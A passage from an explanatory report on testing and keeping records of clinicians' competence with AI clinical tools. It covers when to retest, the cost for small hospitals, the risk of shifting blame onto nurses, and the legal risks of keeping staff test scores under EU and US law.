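Clinicians' unaided performance can also change while everything else stays the same. The Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI after it came into routine use than they had before. If a hospital relies on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes, a two-year-old record of their unaided performance may be too favourable. For important tasks, the hospital should test clinicians on some cases without the tool at each review.

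A department's result also goes out of date as people leave. If 95% of nurses passed last year and untested nurses have since replaced a fifth of the staff, about 76% of the current staff have passed.

Neither the rules above nor the research establishes how often to retest. Retesting every six months or every year is a convenient way to make sure someone checks. The hospital could reasonably lengthen the interval for a stable tool with good results. For a language model that changes often, the events in the table are a better guide to when to retest than a fixed interval.

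### Objections to keeping these records

#### Box-ticking

Record-keeping can become a formality, with staff clicking through the same slides every year. According to interface, a European think tank, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. It argues that the depth of knowledge should depend on a worker's role, and that organisations need a way to measure that knowledge.

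Attendance records can easily become a formality because they look the same whether or not people learned anything. A test with planted errors is harder to turn into a formality because clinicians can fail it, but there is no good evidence yet that keeping the results prevents harm. The best way to keep the test meaningful is to decide beforehand what each result will change. For example, a ward could decide to keep its second check if more than a quarter of nurses trust a falsely low score. If no result has changed anything after two years, the hospital should shorten the test or drop it.

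#### Cost for small hospitals

Most of the work in a test is writing it, and a small hospital needs the same questions as a large one. Suppose the questions and cases take 30 hours to prepare, and each nurse needs 15 minutes to take the test:

| Hospital | Preparation | Nurses' time | Total per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nurses | 30 hours | 10 hours | 60 minutes |
| 1,000 nurses | 30 hours | 250 hours | 17 minutes |
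| 40 nurses, sharing preparation with nine similar hospitals | 3 hours | 10 hours | 20 minutes |

Hospitals can remove most of the disadvantage by sharing questions about what a product is for and which data it needs. Each hospital can then add questions about its own cut-off and the share of alarms that are correct on its wards. Makers could write the shared questions, but they have a reason to make them easy, so a group of hospitals or a professional society would be a better author.

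Even with sharing, a clinic with three doctors cannot run a useful silent test of a rare condition, and it may have nobody to organise a simulation. It may only be practical for the clinic to use a short list of must-pass facts and a rule about when not to use the tool. In that case, it should choose tools whose mistakes are easy to notice or do little harm.

#### Blame shifted to clinicians

A signed statement can protect the hospital and the tool's maker more than the patient. If a nurse has signed that she understands a sepsis alert's limits and then misses a case, the hospital can point to her signature, even if she had 12 patients and the screen was misleading. The Australian guide adds to this worry by making clinicians broadly accountable.

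This is a good reason to be careful about what clinicians sign. They can fairly confirm that they received certain information and will follow certain rules, but they should not have to promise to catch every error, which the experiments suggest nobody can do. Pooled results can also protect staff. If 18 of 40 trained nurses trust the same wrong score, there is a good case that the hospital should have changed the screen, and it is hard to argue that another nurse who trusts the score is unusually careless.

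The law also places responsibility on hospitals and the makers of AI tools. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support. An overseer with no time to check the output arguably lacks that support. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective AI tool can claim against its maker without proving negligence.

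#### Staff scores in court

A hospital's lawyers may prefer that it have no test scores. Suppose a nurse answers three of six must-pass questions correctly, the hospital lets her use the alert anyway, and a patient dies after she trusts a low risk score. Her test result would help the family's case against the hospital.

A low score with no follow-up would count against the hospital because it would show that the hospital knew about a danger and did nothing. A low score followed by more teaching and a second test is evidence of care. Keeping no record is also a legal risk. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends good records because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. The European Commission noted in 2025 that penalties for breaching Article 4 of the AI Act might be more likely where an incident was due to poor training. The Act creates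 no right to compensation, but injured people can sue under national law.

Fear of lawsuits could still make the records worse. Staff who expect a lawyer to read their answers may refuse to take part or may share the questions in advance, and managers may choose a test that everyone passes. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping results anonymous while it tries out a tool. Once the tool is in use, the hospital needs to record only the date, the version and whether the person met the standard in the individual's file. The detailed answers stay with those who run the training.

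US law protects some of this material from use in court. Federal law covers certain analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, and many states protect peer reviews of clinicians. These protections vary and may not cover ordinary training records, so a hospital should get legal advice before the first test. It should also set a fixed period for keeping the scores, since deleting them after an incident would look like concealment and could be illegal.
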